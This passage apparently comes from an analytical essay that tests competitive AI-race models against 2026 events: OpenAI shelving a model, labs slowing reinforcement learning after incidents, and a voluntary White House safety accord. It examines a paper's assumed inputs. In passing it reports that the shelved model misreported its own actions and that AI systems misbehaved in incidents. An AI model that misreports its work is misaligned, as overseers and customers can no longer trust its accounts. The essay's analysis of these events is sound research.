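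This seems to contradict the idea that competition forces companies to cut safety, but whether it contradicts Armstrong's model depends on where OpenAI thought it stood. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company said early that month that its newest model surpassed Anthropic's best, but it was also striving to regain the initiative. Restraint would fit the model if OpenAI believed its lead was comfortable enough to hold back without falling behind, and would count against the model if OpenAI thought it was behind or only just ahead. Public sources do not show which it believed.

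A model that misreports its own actions is a bad product, so a firm with no fear of a shared catastrophe might still withhold it to protect its customers and reputation. The decision is also a weak test because OpenAI gave up fairly little by making it. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Counting only the shelved model would also mean choosing a case by its outcome. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then announced on 3 September that the company was releasing GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, as its first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Within two months, OpenAI paused work, released a model with new dangers and refused to release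 another. A useful test would compare all the release decisions of OpenAI and its rivals with what each company believed about the others at the time.

These events bear more directly on Tan's prediction that a "warning shot" would not slow a race. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that, to improve safety, they had slowed reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If they did, the incidents seem to have had the effect that Tan rules out. But in Tan's formula, players wait for a larger prize if they come to think a safe deployment is less likely, and the incidents may have changed that estimate. The incidents also exposed each company to blame, which harms the company itself. The evidence is therefore stronger against the broad claim that competitors ignore warnings than against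 the formula.

The two slowdowns could also be an example of the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, or both companies may have reacted separately to the same bad news. Researchers could distinguish these explanations using records of each company's internal discussions about what the other would do, but not using announcements.

### A race model applied to the White House accord

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The paper concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company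 still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

In the model's main case, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A shared rule on how much computing power they use to make AI more capable would extend this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Audits could still help by increasing safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also race faster.

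These figures look like forecasts, but hardly any of the inputs are measurements.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of the accord | No limit on speed | Published text |
| Length of the dangerous period at full speed | 18 months | A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same scenario |
| Number of competitors | 3 | The same scenario |
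| Computing power spent on capability research | 50% | Imposed |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year lead | Multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing companies choose the 50% above |

The last row is a measure of decisiveness. The paper assumes how hard the companies race and calculates how decisive the contest would have to be to make them do so, rather than estimating decisiveness from how AI customers or investors respond to a lead. The companies' behaviour therefore cannot count as a successful prediction. The results also depend heavily on the scenario. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

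The conclusion about the accord depends less on these numbers, because it follows from the assumption that audits leave the reward for speed unchanged. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests one way that assumption could be wrong, since a safety test delayed a release without any rule on speed. But the model is about the pace of research, and OpenAI turned straight to more capable models, so its research may not have slowed. An auditor with enough access could test the prediction by collecting records of how each company divided its computing power before and after 29 September.

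### What each source can observe

| | Experiments | Live company records | Archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Paid volunteers or language models | The competitors themselves | The competitors themselves |
| Stakes | A few pounds | Profits, reputation and possibly a shared catastrophe | War, national power and possibly a shared catastrophe |
| Enmity and decisiveness | Set through the rules of the game | Inferred from public words and actions | Inferred from private papers and actions |
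| Risk belief | The researcher states the true odds, though players may misjudge them | Published before the outcome, often without numbers | Private letters and minutes, mixed with later memories |
| Knowledge of the rival | Controlled | Product releases are visible, private estimates mostly are not | Intelligence files, usually fuller for one side |
| Precautions | Every choice | What companies disclose or reviewers see | Whatever safety records survive |
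| Outcome | Known within minutes | Still unknown | Known, which invites hindsight |

Experiments isolate causes better than live records or archives do, but the existing AI-race games have not yet included a danger that all the players share. Live records are less exposed to hindsight and survivorship bias than archives are, because researchers can choose their cases and write down their predictions before anyone knows how the race ends. Archives are better evidence of motives, because people who write privately have less reason to impress a rival or a regulator. OpenAI has given public reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but only its internal messages could show whether anyone there argued that Anthropic was too close for OpenAI to wait.
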